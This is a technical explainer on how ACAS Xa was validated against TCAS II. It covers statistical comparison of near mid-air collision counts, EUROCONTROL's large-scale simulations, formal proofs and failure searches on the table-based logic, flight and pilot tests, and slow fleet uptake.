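Suppose that, in one set of encounters, TCAS II leaves 100 NMACs and ACAS Xa leaves 80. That looks like a 20% improvement, but both counts would come out differently with a fresh set. If the counts are independent, the standard error of their difference is roughly the square root of their sum:

(100 − 80) ÷ √(100 + 80) ≈ 1.5 standard errors

Two equally good systems would produce a gap at least this large, in this direction, about 7% of the time. With ten times as many NMACs, the same 20% improvement is far more convincing:

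(1,000 − 800) ÷ √(1,000 + 800) ≈ 4.7 standard errors

Chance alone would produce that gap about once in a million trials. But these are the NMACs that remain after a system has prevented most of them. At a risk ratio of 5%, a set must contain 20,000 encounters that would have ended in an NMAC without a system for 1,000 NMACs to remain.

Running both systems on the same encounters reduces the number needed. Encounters in which both fail, or both succeed, do not help to tell them apart, so only the others count. Suppose that 70 NMACs are common to both systems in the first example. ACAS Xa then prevents 30 that occur with TCAS II, and TCAS II prevents 10 that occur with ACAS Xa:

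(30 − 10) ÷ √(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2 standard errors

The totals are still 100 and 80, but the evidence is now strong. EUROCONTROL used this method, McNemar's test, for yes-or-no outcomes and aimed for at least 95% confidence in each result.

### American simulations

ICAO cites American studies in which ACAS Xa reduced NMACs by about 20% compared with TCAS II. These studies rely on Lincoln Laboratory's "correlated" encounter model, whose structure the European team copied and adapted. The model covers encounters in which both aircraft have transponders and at least one is in contact with a controller. Their movements may be related because a controller may already have tried to separate them.

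The FAA also has an encounter generator for stress tests. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* describes an earlier use of it, with more than eight million encounters derived from recorded American tracks. One aim was to see how the revised reversal logic performed when one pilot ignored the RA. According to EUROCONTROL, ACAS Xa was more resilient than TCAS II in tests with an enhanced version of the generator. In American simulations of encounters like Überlingen, ACAS Xa was safer by a factor of more than three. It also performed better in simulations with several aircraft at once.

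Early expectations were even higher, with a speaker quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation saying that simulations suggested ACAS X would be 10 to 20 times better than TCAS II at avoiding an NMAC once separation had been lost. Gains of 20%, threefold and tenfold can't be compared directly, because each depends on the mix of encounters simulated. The improvement will be much larger in a set of cases that TCAS II handles badly than in a set that represents everyday traffic.

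### Change Proposal 1

EUROCONTROL tested a corrected version of the 2018 specification. The first revision, EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1*, corrected problems found during the first implementations and, at the request of EASA and the FAA, included further changes from a public consultation. Change Proposal 1 (CP1) then amended that revision, changing the part of ACAS Xa that selects advisories but not the part that tracks other aircraft.

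The FAA's validation report on CP1 dates from January 2020. In February, the agency issued the corrected design as TSO-C219, a standard for approving equipment. Appendix A of that standard lists the differences from the earlier specification. The European results below apply to the corrected system and may not apply to ACAS Xa as the industry bodies first specified it.

### The design of the European validation

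EUROCONTROL carried out the work between 2020 and 2022 so that EASA could decide whether to allow ACAS Xa in European airspace. To measure collision risk, the team used the safety model to generate nine million close encounters, as many as would occur in about 30 billion flight hours. The team simulated them with different combinations of equipment and behaviour. This required about 140 million runs and took three months on cloud computers.

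To measure alerts, the team replayed 1,628 recorded encounters in which at least one of the two systems would have issued an RA. If these were too few for a clear result, it added 200,000 encounters from the second version of the model.

In most runs, pilots followed ICAO's standard response, which is almost the same as the fixed response in the 2011 prototype's basic model. In other runs, one of two equipped aircraft ignored its RAs. The team also varied whether the sensors had errors and whether the intruder broadcast its position by ADS-B.

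The last condition matters because ACAS Xa relies on these broadcasts more than TCAS II does. ACAS Xa tracks each aircraft both from its broadcasts and by interrogation. It normally bases its advisories on the broadcasts, which give better results, and checks them against the interrogations. If the two disagree or the broadcast data are poor, it relies on interrogation from then on.

EUROCONTROL judged the results against criteria that SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, had set in 2015. Ten were "Priority 1", which SESAR defined as potential showstoppers. These included a risk ratio at least 5% lower than with TCAS II, at least 5% fewer RAs, and corrective RAs in at least 95% of very close encounters. A shortfall on a "Priority 2" criterion was acceptable if improvements elsewhere made up for it.

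### Collision risk

Overall, ACAS Xa was safer. These are EUROCONTROL's risk ratios:

| Encounters | TCAS II 7.1 | ACAS Xa, intruder without ADS-B | ACAS Xa, intruder with ADS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, pilots follow RAs | 4.9% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Both aircraft equipped, one pilot ignores RAs | 3.9% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Both aircraft equipped, pilots follow RAs, 5,000–13,500 feet | 0.36% | 0.46% | 0.40% |

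EUROCONTROL calculated from the unrounded figures that the gain in the first row was 16% without ADS-B and 24% with it, and that the gain in the second row was about 47%.

Without a collision avoidance system, the simulated encounters would have produced 3,835 NMACs. The percentages in the first row correspond to roughly 188 NMACs with TCAS II and 161 or 142 with ACAS Xa. The counts of 188 and 161 would differ by only 1.4 standard errors if they were independent. But both systems were tested on the same encounters, so EUROCONTROL could report more than 99% confidence that ACAS Xa was safer.

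Almost all the remaining risk comes from encounters with aircraft that have no collision avoidance system. Encounters between two equipped aircraft accounted for about 2,280 of the original 3,835 NMACs, but only about four of those that remained. In these encounters, EUROCONTROL found no significant overall difference between the two systems, since both had risk ratios below 0.2%. The 16% to 24% improvement therefore comes mainly from encounters with unequipped aircraft, which are typically small. EUROCONTROL recommended studying whether to encourage more of these aircraft to carry ADS-B.

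Whether pilots follow their RAs affects risk more than which system they use. When one of two equipped aircraft ignores its RAs, the risk ratio with TCAS II rises from under 0.2% to 3.9%. ACAS Xa removes nearly half of that risk. EUROCONTROL considers this a substantial benefit because many pilots in European airspace do not follow their RAs adequately.

The results were less uniform when the team separated them by altitude:

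| Altitude (feet) | All encounters, no sensor errors | Both aircraft equipped with the same system, with sensor errors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5,000 | ACAS Xa safer | ACAS Xa safer if the intruder has ADS-B |
| 5,000–13,500 | No significant difference | TCAS II safer |
| 13,500–28,500 | No significant difference | ACAS Xa safer if the intruder has ADS-B |
| Above 28,500 | No significant difference | ACAS Xa safer |
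| All altitudes | ACAS Xa safer | No significant difference |

Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS II was also safer than ACAS Xa when both aircraft were equipped and there were no sensor errors, with more than 99% confidence. The difference was so small that measuring it took 6.6 million of the nine million safety encounters. With sensor errors added, ACAS Xa's deficit across all encounters in this band was larger but less certain. ACAS Xa did 39% worse against intruders without ADS-B, with 94% confidence. The simulated errors were the largest that the equipment standards allow, so the real deficit may be smaller.

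The team traced the problem to "vertical chases", in which both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. In some of these, ACAS Xa issued advisories to level off even though the aircraft would then cross in altitude. For example, if one aircraft is descending and another above it is descending much faster, levelling off the first lets the faster one pass through its altitude. If the faster aircraft does not pass through in time, the advisory itself causes an NMAC. Against unequipped aircraft, this happened mostly when the intruder's vertical speed exceeded 5,000 feet per minute. ACAS Xa also issued such advisories in the recorded encounters, where they reduced vertical separation but never caused an NMAC.

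EUROCONTROL argued that better performance with non-compliant pilots outweighs this weakness. With ACAS Xa, the risk ratio for two equipped aircraft in this altitude band is at most 0.1 percentage points higher than with TCAS II. When one pilot ignores the RAs, it is 1.8 points lower. ACAS Xa therefore has the lower overall risk if more than about one pilot in 18 (0.1 ÷ 1.8) fails to comply, and operational studies suggest that the proportion is higher. However, the 1.8 points are an average over all altitudes, so the argument depends on the benefit being about as large between 5,000 and 13,500 feet.

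The team also simulated encounters between an aircraft with ACAS Xa and one with TCAS II. Overall, the risk was about the same as between two TCAS II aircraft if the intruder had ADS-B. Without ADS-B, the weakness between 5,000 and 13,500 feet could make mixed encounters riskier across the airspace as a whole. EUROCONTROL expects most equipped aircraft to have ADS-B.

### Alerts

In the recorded encounters, ACAS Xa issued 638 RAs, compared with 1,624 for TCAS II, a reduction of about 60%. The reduction was 86% in the situation that causes most unwanted alerts in Europe, in which an aircraft levels off 1,000 feet from another in level flight. RAs against aircraft that would pass far to one side fell by 85% if the intruder had ADS-B. Without ADS-B, the recorded data showed no clear reduction.

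The advisories also improved in some respects. In the European recordings, ACAS Xa strengthened its RAs 84% less often than TCAS II against equipped aircraft and about 65% less often against unequipped ones. The earlier ninth version by Holland and colleagues had strengthened RAs more often than TCAS II.

ACAS Xa missed the criterion for very close encounters, which requires a corrective RA in at least 95% of them. These are passes within half a nautical mile and 400 feet near airports, or within one nautical mile and 600 feet en route. Of the 86 in the recordings, TCAS II issued a corrective RA in all but two (97%) and ACAS Xa in all but 13 (85%).

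All 13 encounters involved aircraft that were converging very slowly. This fits the optimized logic's tendency to wait, since slow convergence leaves time to alert later. The safety simulations showed no substantial increase in collision risk from the missing alerts, and working groups of RTCA and EUROCAE accepted them in exchange for fewer alerts overall. That is reasonable if the simulations are right, but a crew that sees another aircraft pass 300 feet away without any instruction may trust the system less. EUROCONTROL therefore recommended that training prepare pilots for such cases.

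ACAS Xa also performed worse in several smaller respects:

- Against unequipped aircraft, it caused 99 departures of more than 300 feet from the intended path, compared with 71 for TCAS II. Large deviations can bring an aircraft close to a third one, although EUROCONTROL expects this to be very rare.
- Also against unequipped aircraft, it gave no TA, or gave one less than five seconds before the RA, in 104 encounters compared with 71. Between equipped aircraft, late or missing TAs became much less common.
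- It reversed its RAs about twice as often against unequipped aircraft.
- It issued six RAs to aircraft that were levelling off at less than 1,500 feet per minute, compared with one for TCAS II. Pilots keep below that speed precisely to avoid such alerts, but six in 12 million flight hours is still very few.

### How far the results can be trusted

Generating more encounters reduces random sampling error, but it doesn't make the model a better description of real traffic. The nine million safety encounters recombine patterns from fewer than 23,000 recorded ones. If a dangerous pattern was missing from the recordings, or the model's simplifications removed it, simulating 30 billion or 300 billion flight hours would not reveal it.

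EUROCONTROL acknowledges that the previous European model did not adequately represent encounters like Überlingen, so engineers had to build a special model that generates only vertical chases. In simulations using an updated version of this model, ACAS Xa was clearly safer than TCAS II when one of two equipped aircraft ignored its RAs. This result applies to a known danger and gives less assurance about dangers that nobody has thought to model.

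The model and the recordings disagreed about some effects of ACAS Xa in encounters with unequipped intruders. Large vertical deviations rose by 39% in the recordings but fell by 31% in the model, and EUROCONTROL considered the recordings more reliable. Instructions to level off across the intruder's altitude became five times as frequent in the recordings, though the numbers were presumably small, and about a quarter less frequent in the model. These same advisories caused the extra NMACs between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. The risk ratios come from a different version of the model, but both versions use the same method, so the safety results may understate how often this problem occurs.

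Encounter models also become outdated as traffic changes. The previous model used data from before 2007, and controllers at Maastricht listed changes since then, including more aircraft above 39,000 feet, more varied descent speeds, and free routing that spreads conflicts over many more points. EUROCONTROL justified using the new model in 2022 partly because the pandemic had kept traffic near the level of 2015 and 2016. The new model includes no forecast of future traffic and no encounters between two aircraft outside air traffic control. The European simulations also left out wind and encounters with more than two aircraft, although the American studies covered encounters with more than two aircraft.

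The pilot model is also simple. The simulated pilots either followed the standard response exactly or did nothing, whereas real pilots may respond late, weakly or in the wrong direction. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019), which covers earlier European work on ACAS Xa, describes a "typical" pilot model with the broader range of responses seen in practice, but EUROCONTROL did not use such a model in 2022. *Development of a Collision Avoidance Validation and Evaluation Tool (CAVEAT)*, a paper on EUROCONTROL's simulator, argues that engineers should simulate the same encounter many times because variable pilot responses and sensor errors make its outcome uncertain.

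There is much less evidence on tracking than on advisories. EUROCONTROL notes that validation of the tracking software used tens of thousands of flight hours, often from flight trials, while validation of the advisories used the equivalent of billions. Faults may therefore appear only in service, as two did in TCAS II equipment despite careful testing.

Finally, an average can improve while some encounters become more dangerous. In the earlier example, NMACs fell by 20 overall, but 10 occurred that would not have happened with TCAS II. Counting induced NMACs separately helps, but the two systems could induce the same number in different encounters. EUROCONTROL found the weakness between 5,000 and 13,500 feet because the SESAR criteria called for separate results by altitude, and found its cause by examining individual encounters.

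The 2015 criteria did not settle whether such a weakness was acceptable. ACAS Xa at least partly met seven of the ten Priority 1 criteria and at least partly missed two, with no significant difference on the other. On a literal reading, missing any of these "showstopper" criteria should have ruled the system out. But SESAR had written them to guide development, not to decide on deployment, and they allowed a marginal loss at some altitudes in return for a substantial overall benefit. EUROCONTROL instead looked for an average loss of safety or a serious loss in any particular area. It found neither and recommended acceptance, and EASA's *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024) treats ACAS Xa as validated for European airspace.

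The simulations support that decision well for the kinds of traffic they represent. They are weaker evidence about rare situations, because a random sample of typical encounters seldom includes them and could therefore miss even a very bad advisory.

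## Proofs and failure searches on the table-based logic

Researchers also searched for bad advisories without relying on random samples to include them. One team proved which advisories are safe in an idealized encounter and compared the table's advisories with them. Others calculated the probability of rare events in the model behind the table, or used a search algorithm to steer simulated encounters towards an NMAC. All of these studies used prototypes, which the developers numbered as successive "runs".

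| | Proof | Model checking | Failure search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | ACAS Xa run 13 | Rebuilt 2011 prototype | ACAS Xa runs 13 and 15 |
| Intruder | Straight line, constant speed, no collision avoidance system | Random vertical accelerations | Random turns and climbs, same system on board |
| Pilot's response | Anything within set limits | Random delay | Five seconds, then three for later advisories |
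| Sensors | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect |

### Safe regions

No system can prevent every NMAC, since two aircraft may already be too close to manoeuvre in time. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) therefore defined a safe region for each advisory. This region contains the positions and speeds from which no NMAC can ever follow, as long as the pilot does at least what the advisory requires.

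The simplest case has two aircraft flying level and head-on, one of which receives an RA to climb. If its pilot responds at once, the advisory is safe when

h < vT − v²/(2a) − 100

Here h is the intruder's height above the climbing aircraft in feet, v is the advised climb rate in feet per second, and a is the acceleration. T is the number of seconds before the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally, and it must be long enough for the aircraft to reach the advised climb rate. The first term is the height the aircraft would gain by climbing at the full rate from the start. The second term subtracts the height it fails to gain while accelerating, and the 100 feet is the vertical limit of an NMAC.

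An advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute gives v = 25 feet per second, and a quarter of g is about 8 feet per second squared. With 20 seconds left, the limit is 500 − 39 − 100 = 361 feet. If the intruder is 300 feet higher, the aircraft climbs 461 feet and passes at least 161 feet above it. If the intruder is 400 feet higher, the margin could be as little as 61 feet, so the advisory is outside its safe region.

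Jeannin and colleagues also derived regions for a pilot who responds late and may accelerate the wrong way before responding. In the same example, three seconds of downward acceleration at a third of g would lower the limit from 361 feet to about 73.

To prove that the regions are correct, the team modelled the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines separate decisions (the advisories) with continuous motion. Using KeYmaera, a theorem prover for such systems, they proved that no NMAC will occur if the aircraft starts in the safe region of the current advisory and the system only switches to advisories that are safe at that moment. The proof represents speeds, accelerations and delays as symbols, so it covers infinitely many encounters and remains valid if engineers change the numbers.

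The proof uses a condition that must hold at every future moment, and checking it for billions of situations would take too long. The team therefore derived inequalities like the one above for each part of the flight path and proved them equivalent to the original condition. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses this pair of formulas as a case study in carrying a safety proof from one version of a model to another.

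### Comparing run 13 with the safe regions

The horizontal part of the run 13 table covers 698,819 combinations of range, relative speed and angle, and the other part covers 928,125 combinations of relative altitude, vertical speeds and previous advisory. Pairing them gives 648,591,384,375 situations. Jeannin and colleagues checked the table's advisory in every one. They counted a situation as a counterexample if that advisory failed the safety condition and another advisory would have met it.

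With a three-second pilot delay, 15.2 billion of the situations, or 2.3%, were counterexamples. With an immediate response, 15.6 billion were, or 2.4%. The other 97.7% with the delay were not all safe, because they include situations in which no advisory met the condition. The comparison also gives every grid point the same weight, including some that hardly ever occur, so 2.3% is not the chance of a bad advisory in flight. In one published counterexample, for instance, the aircraft is climbing at 10,000 feet per minute.

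Some counterexamples are also very marginal. In one, the intruder is 1,000 feet above and 150 feet to the side, descending at 3,000 feet per minute, and the table issues no advisory. In the model, the pilot can then climb for a second before receiving a descend advisory. The aircraft eventually pass 99.84 feet apart vertically and 484 feet apart horizontally, just close enough to count as an NMAC.

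Others were more serious. In an example from the team's longer paper, one aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 20 seconds away, 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If both continue, they will cross in altitude and pass about 560 feet apart. Instead, the table issues a "do not climb" advisory to the climbing aircraft. If the pilot obeys immediately and no further advisory follows, the aircraft levels off almost in the intruder's path, and they pass about 30 feet apart.

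When the team inspected the table after a similar case, they found that its inaccurate estimate of the time to the closest horizontal approach was a major cause, so the developers began improving that part of the system.

### Allowing for later advisories

The developers objected to many of the other counterexamples because an early advisory doesn't need to keep the aircraft apart forever. ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it a few seconds later, so it often starts with a mild instruction. The full system resolved many of the counterexamples the team ran in it by issuing later advisories.

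Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) responded with a weaker condition in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. They called an advisory "safeable" if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. For a climb advisory, they calculated the lowest and highest paths the aircraft might follow before a second advisory takes effect. The first advisory is safeable if the strongest climb would still be safe from the lowest path, or the strongest descent from the highest. The proof assumes that the system can always find another safeable advisory when it needs one, which the team expected but did not prove.

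They repeated the comparison with 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The original condition gave about 15 billion counterexamples for each combination, while the safeable condition gave between 32 million and 899 million.

These remaining cases deserve more attention because a later advisory may come too late. In one, the equipped aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 300 feet above it is descending at 3,000. They are 1,500 feet apart horizontally and closing slowly. The table advises the pilot to maintain the descent. The strongest descent available, 2,500 feet per minute, is too slow to stay below the intruder, and a reversal would take effect too late to prevent the NMAC. An initial instruction not to descend, followed by a climb, would have prevented it.

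Checking every grid point does not verify the table, because in flight the system interpolates between points and can choose an option that is not the best at any of them. Suppose a climb costs 0.01 at one point and 0.05 at the next, a descent costs 0.05 and 0.01, and no advisory costs 0.025 at both. Halfway between them, the climb and the descent each cost 0.03, so the system issues no advisory. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test, not a verification. The comparison also left out the online costs.

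The other major simplification is the assumption that the intruder flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* removes this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two independent players, so the intruder may change course. Its theorems give conditions under which some manoeuvre will always avoid a collision, but they do not establish whether the table selects that manoeuvre.

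### Calculating probabilities in the model

The safe regions show whether an NMAC is possible after an advisory, but not how likely it is. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) addressed likelihood with probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability of an event from every state of a model. The developers of the 2011 prototype had already calculated this probability for NMACs, but the 2014 analysis could also check sequences of events, such as an advisory that disappears and then returns. Because access to the version then under development was restricted, the two researchers rebuilt the 2011 prototype from its published description.

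They first looked at the pilot's influence. Among all the starting situations, the highest probability of an NMAC was about 7 in 10,000. When they considered only cases in which the pilot responded immediately to every advisory, this maximum fell to about 2 in 100 million. In this model, nearly all the remaining risk comes from late or missing pilot responses. The most likely NMAC with a prompt pilot required the intruder to increase its climb rate and then reduce it again at the wrong moment.

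The researchers also found a region in which the prototype gave no alert although an NMAC was likely. It covers level aircraft within 100 feet of each other vertically and less than about 12 seconds from the closest horizontal approach. The chance of entering this region was at most 0.3% from any starting point. They attribute the lack of an alert to the chosen costs and note that it could mislead a pilot.

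The costs may also explain a "split" advisory, in which the prototype advised a climb, cancelled the advisory after two seconds, and advised a descent a second later. In the 2011 prototype, a direct reversal has a cost of 0.01. A new alert after a cancellation has the same cost, but the second of silence before it has a reward of 0.0001. The split therefore has a slightly lower total cost of 0.0099, although it is probably at least as confusing for the crew. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suggested this explanation but did not test it.

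In their other experiments, they evaluated the same table on finer and finer grids, and the calculated probability of an NMAC fell from 4.9 to 2.9 in 10,000. In 38.8 million simulations without a grid, it was about 2.5 in 10,000. The coarse grid had therefore overestimated the risk, which is safer than underestimating it.

Tables computed on a finer grid with the same costs allowed more NMACs and issued fewer alerts. They scored better on the optimizer's own measure because the extra detail let them avoid the penalty for alerting. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou concluded that designers need to choose the costs again whenever they change the grid, and wrote an algorithm to search for suitable ones. With new costs, a finer altitude grid reduced NMACs by about 15% without worsening the other measures, while a finer grid for vertical speed alone gained only about 0.5%. The researchers recommended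 refining altitude first if memory is limited.

*Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016) applies the same kind of analysis to a model of aircraft flight and ACAS X. For every state, the analysis gives the probability of a chosen event and the most likely sequence of states leading to that event.

These calculations are exhaustive, but only within the model. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou varied the grid and the pilot's compliance but kept the random accelerations used to compute the table. If real intruders manoeuvre in ways this model treats as almost impossible, the optimizer gives those manoeuvres almost no weight and the check shows almost no risk from them. The safe regions avoid this particular problem because their model is independent of the one used to build the table.

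### Searching for the most likely failure

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, gave up exhaustive coverage to test the prototype software itself. They belonged to the ACAS X validation team, and the FAA gave them the software in compiled form. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to obtain a high reward. The algorithm controls how the simulated pilots fly when they are not following an advisory, and searches for flight behavior that leads to an NMAC.

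Almost any system fails if the other aircraft behaves strangely enough, so the team wanted the most likely path to an NMAC. They defined the reward as follows:

- at each step, the logarithm of the probability density of the chosen manoeuvre
- at the end, a fixed reward if there was an NMAC
- otherwise, a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities themselves. Two manoeuvres with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 have a combined probability of 0.05, and ln 0.5 + ln 0.1 = ln 0.05. The path with the highest total is therefore the most likely one. The distance penalty guides the algorithm before it has found any NMAC, because the penalty is smaller for harmless encounters that came closer to an NMAC.

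The algorithm could not see or set the software's internal state. It could, however, choose the seed, the number that determines the simulator's random values, at every step. The same series of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the algorithm can return to any earlier point by replaying them. It builds a tree in which each branch is a seed, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At each fork it selects the seed with the highest value of

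average reward so far + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

where N is the number of visits to the fork, n is the number of times it has tried that seed, and c sets how much it explores. The second term favors seeds that the algorithm has seldom tried, so that it does not settle too early on one path. It also adds new seeds gradually. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, it completes the encounter with random seeds and then updates the averages along the path.

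For run 13, the team searched from 100 starting situations with two aircraft, simulating 2,000 encounters from each. The search found an NMAC from 18 of the starting situations, while ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. The algorithm steered the simulations towards failure, so the 18% is not a failure rate. A search that finds no NMAC also doesn't prove that none can occur.

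In several of the NMACs, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the pilot began to climb from below the intruder. Others involved fast turns, a sudden climb or descent just before the aircraft passed, or a pilot who manoeuvred against the advisory before complying. Most had more than one cause. Lee and colleagues judged such cases extremely unlikely in operation and noted that alerting earlier to prevent them would also produce more unnecessary alerts.

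With three aircraft, the search found NMACs from 25 of 100 starting situations. Some resulted from a flaw in coordination. The systems exchange messages in pairs, so one neighbour can tell an aircraft not to climb while the other tells it not to descend. Normally that aircraft stays level and the others move around it. In these encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and held the same vertical speed, so none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of the problem, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it.

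### Where ACAS Xa fails and TCAS II does not

Lee and colleagues then ran two simulations side by side, one with run 15 of ACAS Xa and the other with TCAS II version 7.1. They changed the reward so that the algorithm searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other succeeded. They kept the ten highest-reward paths from each of 2,700 starting situations.

| | NMAC paths found | Starting situations involved |
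|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa fails, TCAS II succeeds | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS II fails, ACAS Xa succeeds | 39 | 22 |

The second column is the better comparison, because paths from the same start are often variations on one failure. Both columns agree with ordinary simulations, in which the same version of ACAS Xa had between 17% and 54% fewer NMACs than TCAS II. But the columns count only what a limited search found and do not measure risk.

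In one rare encounter, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 4,200 feet per minute. ACAS Xa told both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could do so. It then strengthened the same advisories, which brought the aircraft back together. With TCAS II, which issued no RA, the aircraft passed safely. In two other rare encounters, ACAS Xa's optimized logic alerted too late to prevent an NMAC, while TCAS II prevented it by alerting earlier.

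The failures of TCAS II often involved a change of direction at the wrong time. In one almost head-on encounter, TCAS II issued its first RAs just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so following them reduced the separation. It then reversed them, but the pilots' delayed response led to a second crossing and then a third, where the NMAC occurred. ACAS Xa issued its advisories slightly earlier and kept to them. Lee and colleagues think ACAS Xa's better tracking of the intruder's altitude may have contributed.

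### Effects on the design

The clearest change was to the estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers set out to improve after a counterexample from the proofs. Independently of the proofs, the developers found the harmful "do not climb" behaviour in simulation and were correcting it in a later version. Jeannin and colleagues also turned safeable counterexamples into short test encounters and shared them with the designers.

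They also proposed building the safe regions into ACAS X. The optimizer could put a prohibitive cost on advisories outside them, a separate monitor could replace unsafe advisories, or the system could add an online cost during flight. In 2015 they were discussing these options with the developers. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also discussed their work with members of the ACAS X team, but their paper makes recommendations but describes no resulting change. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the developers, who used them to guide the design and assess the remaining risk.

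Fixing individual counterexamples did not remove every difficulty with the encounter geometries that produced them. The safeable counterexample with two descending aircraft is a vertical chase. EUROCONTROL later found a weakness in ACAS Xa in the same kind of encounter, although the faulty advisory there was to level off rather than to keep descending.

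## Flight tests, pilot studies and use in service

In a simulation, sensors and pilots behave as the engineers have specified. Flight tests and studies with real crews show whether the equipment can track other aircraft over busy radio frequencies, whether pilots understand the display, and whether they respond as quickly as the engineers assumed.

### Flight tests

Flight trials supplied some of the data for validating ACAS Xa's tracking software, but detailed accounts of individual test campaigns are easier to find for the unmanned-aircraft and helicopter versions.

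NASA flew ACAS Xu on Ikhana, its unmanned research aircraft, at Edwards Air Force Base in California in November and December 2014. General Atomics worked with NASA to install the equipment. Marston's *ACAS-Xu Initial Self-Separation Flight Tests* documents the series, which tested whether an unmanned aircraft could keep far enough from other traffic to avoid needing an emergency manoeuvre. Design World reported that the results would help the FAA develop ACAS Xu.

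In a larger campaign in 2015, NASA and its partners flew more than 200 encounters over eight weeks to study when an unmanned aircraft should alert its remote pilot to other traffic. Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA and Partners Complete Third Phase of UAS Detect and Avoid Testing* (2015) describes some tests in which Ikhana alerted its pilot and others in which it flew a programmed avoidance manoeuvre by itself. NASA's programme director called the results promising but expected to make minor refinements to the algorithms. The team also planned to fly a stand-in for an unmanned aircraft among real and virtual traffic, but cancelled this part after three data collection flights. The campaign covered detect-and-avoid technology in general, so its results do not measure ACAS Xu alone.

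The helicopter version, ACAS Xr, has flown more recently. NASA test pilots completed 33 planned test runs over Long Island Sound at 90 or 20 knots, following some RAs by hand and letting the aircraft fly others automatically. They rated the alerts and guidance positively. Sagetech, an avionics company, ran three further test events for the FAA, each with planned encounters and a flight near a busy airport to test surveillance. One difficulty was that the directional antenna's size and weight make it hard to fit on some aircraft. Sagetech describes all three events as successful, but put the issues and anomalies in separate test reports.

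Flight tests cannot measure collision risk, partly because the encounters that matter most are too dangerous to fly. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* describes tests in which a remote pilot about 50 miles away commanded a Cessna 208B while a second Cessna flew converging paths. The engineers designed the encounters to imitate a loss of safe separation, but strictly limited how the aircraft could fly near their closest approach.

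The tests also include far too few encounters to measure the rate of NMACs. In EUROCONTROL's simulations, TCAS II left about one NMAC for every 48,000 encounters. At that rate, 200 encounters would have about a 0.4% chance of producing even one. Engineers choose the geometry of test encounters in advance, so the encounters are not a random sample of traffic either.

### How crews respond

According to FlightGlobal, ACAS Xa's displays and alerts are familiar to crews, but it does not always alert in the same encounters as TCAS II. Pilot studies therefore need to test whether crews respond correctly to its alerts and trust the system when it does not alert.

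Rorie (2023) tested the first point with ACAS Xr. Six helicopter pilots each flew 60 encounters over two days in a full-motion simulator of an electric vertical take-off aircraft. Half the encounters used the basic collision avoidance configuration, and half used a detect-and-avoid configuration with additional guidance. In each half, each pilot faced ten conflicts in cruise, ten in hover and ten on approach to a heliport. The pilots consistently responded to RAs in under five seconds, the delay the standard pilot model assumes for a first advisory.

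This supports the five-second assumption, but only under favorable conditions. A pilot who meets 60 conflicts in two days expects the next one, whereas an airline crew may receive an RA without warning during a busy approach. The pilots also flew a different kind of aircraft with a different version of ACAS X. Their response times do not show whether airline crews will accept the later alerts of ACAS Xa, or the slow convergences in which it gives no instruction.

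Compliance in everyday operations matters even more, because EUROCONTROL's case for accepting ACAS Xa depends partly on how many pilots disregard RAs. The operational studies behind that case covered crews using TCAS II, since ACAS Xa was not yet allowed in European airspace. Only data from aircraft carrying ACAS Xa can show whether compliance improves because pilots take alerts more seriously when fewer are unnecessary, or worsens because missing alerts reduce their trust.

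### Approved equipment and fleet uptake

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that no operational ACAS Xa system had been deployed, although the industry bodies had completed the equipment standard in 2018. No ACAS Xa hardware was available for the CRJ regional jets covered by its investigation. In January 2026 there were therefore no monitoring results from service, and the case for ACAS Xa still rested on simulation and testing.

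The NTSB attributes much of the delay to Europe. Boeing and Airbus would not modify their aircraft to carry a system that they could not certify for European airspace, and the EU did not permit ACAS Xa until March 2025. Airlines still have no legal obligation to replace TCAS II. In March 2022 the FAA ended the approval standard for new TCAS II designs, so manufacturers can no longer certify them in the United States, but they can continue to produce existing designs indefinitely. The NTSB expects a forced change only if components for those designs become unavailable.

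### False signals

A security advisory in January 2025 gave operators another reason to consider upgrading. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes two weaknesses in TCAS II version 7.1 and earlier. Researchers from Genova University, the Swiss defence agency armasuisse and the Centre for High Defense Studies had reported them.

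One weakness in TCAS II lets an attacker turn off RAs by impersonating a ground station. Ground stations can change the system's sensitivity setting by radio, and at the lowest setting the system gives no RAs. The attack works only with transponders built to older standards. According to CISA, upgrading to ACAS X or installing a newer transponder fully fixes the problem.

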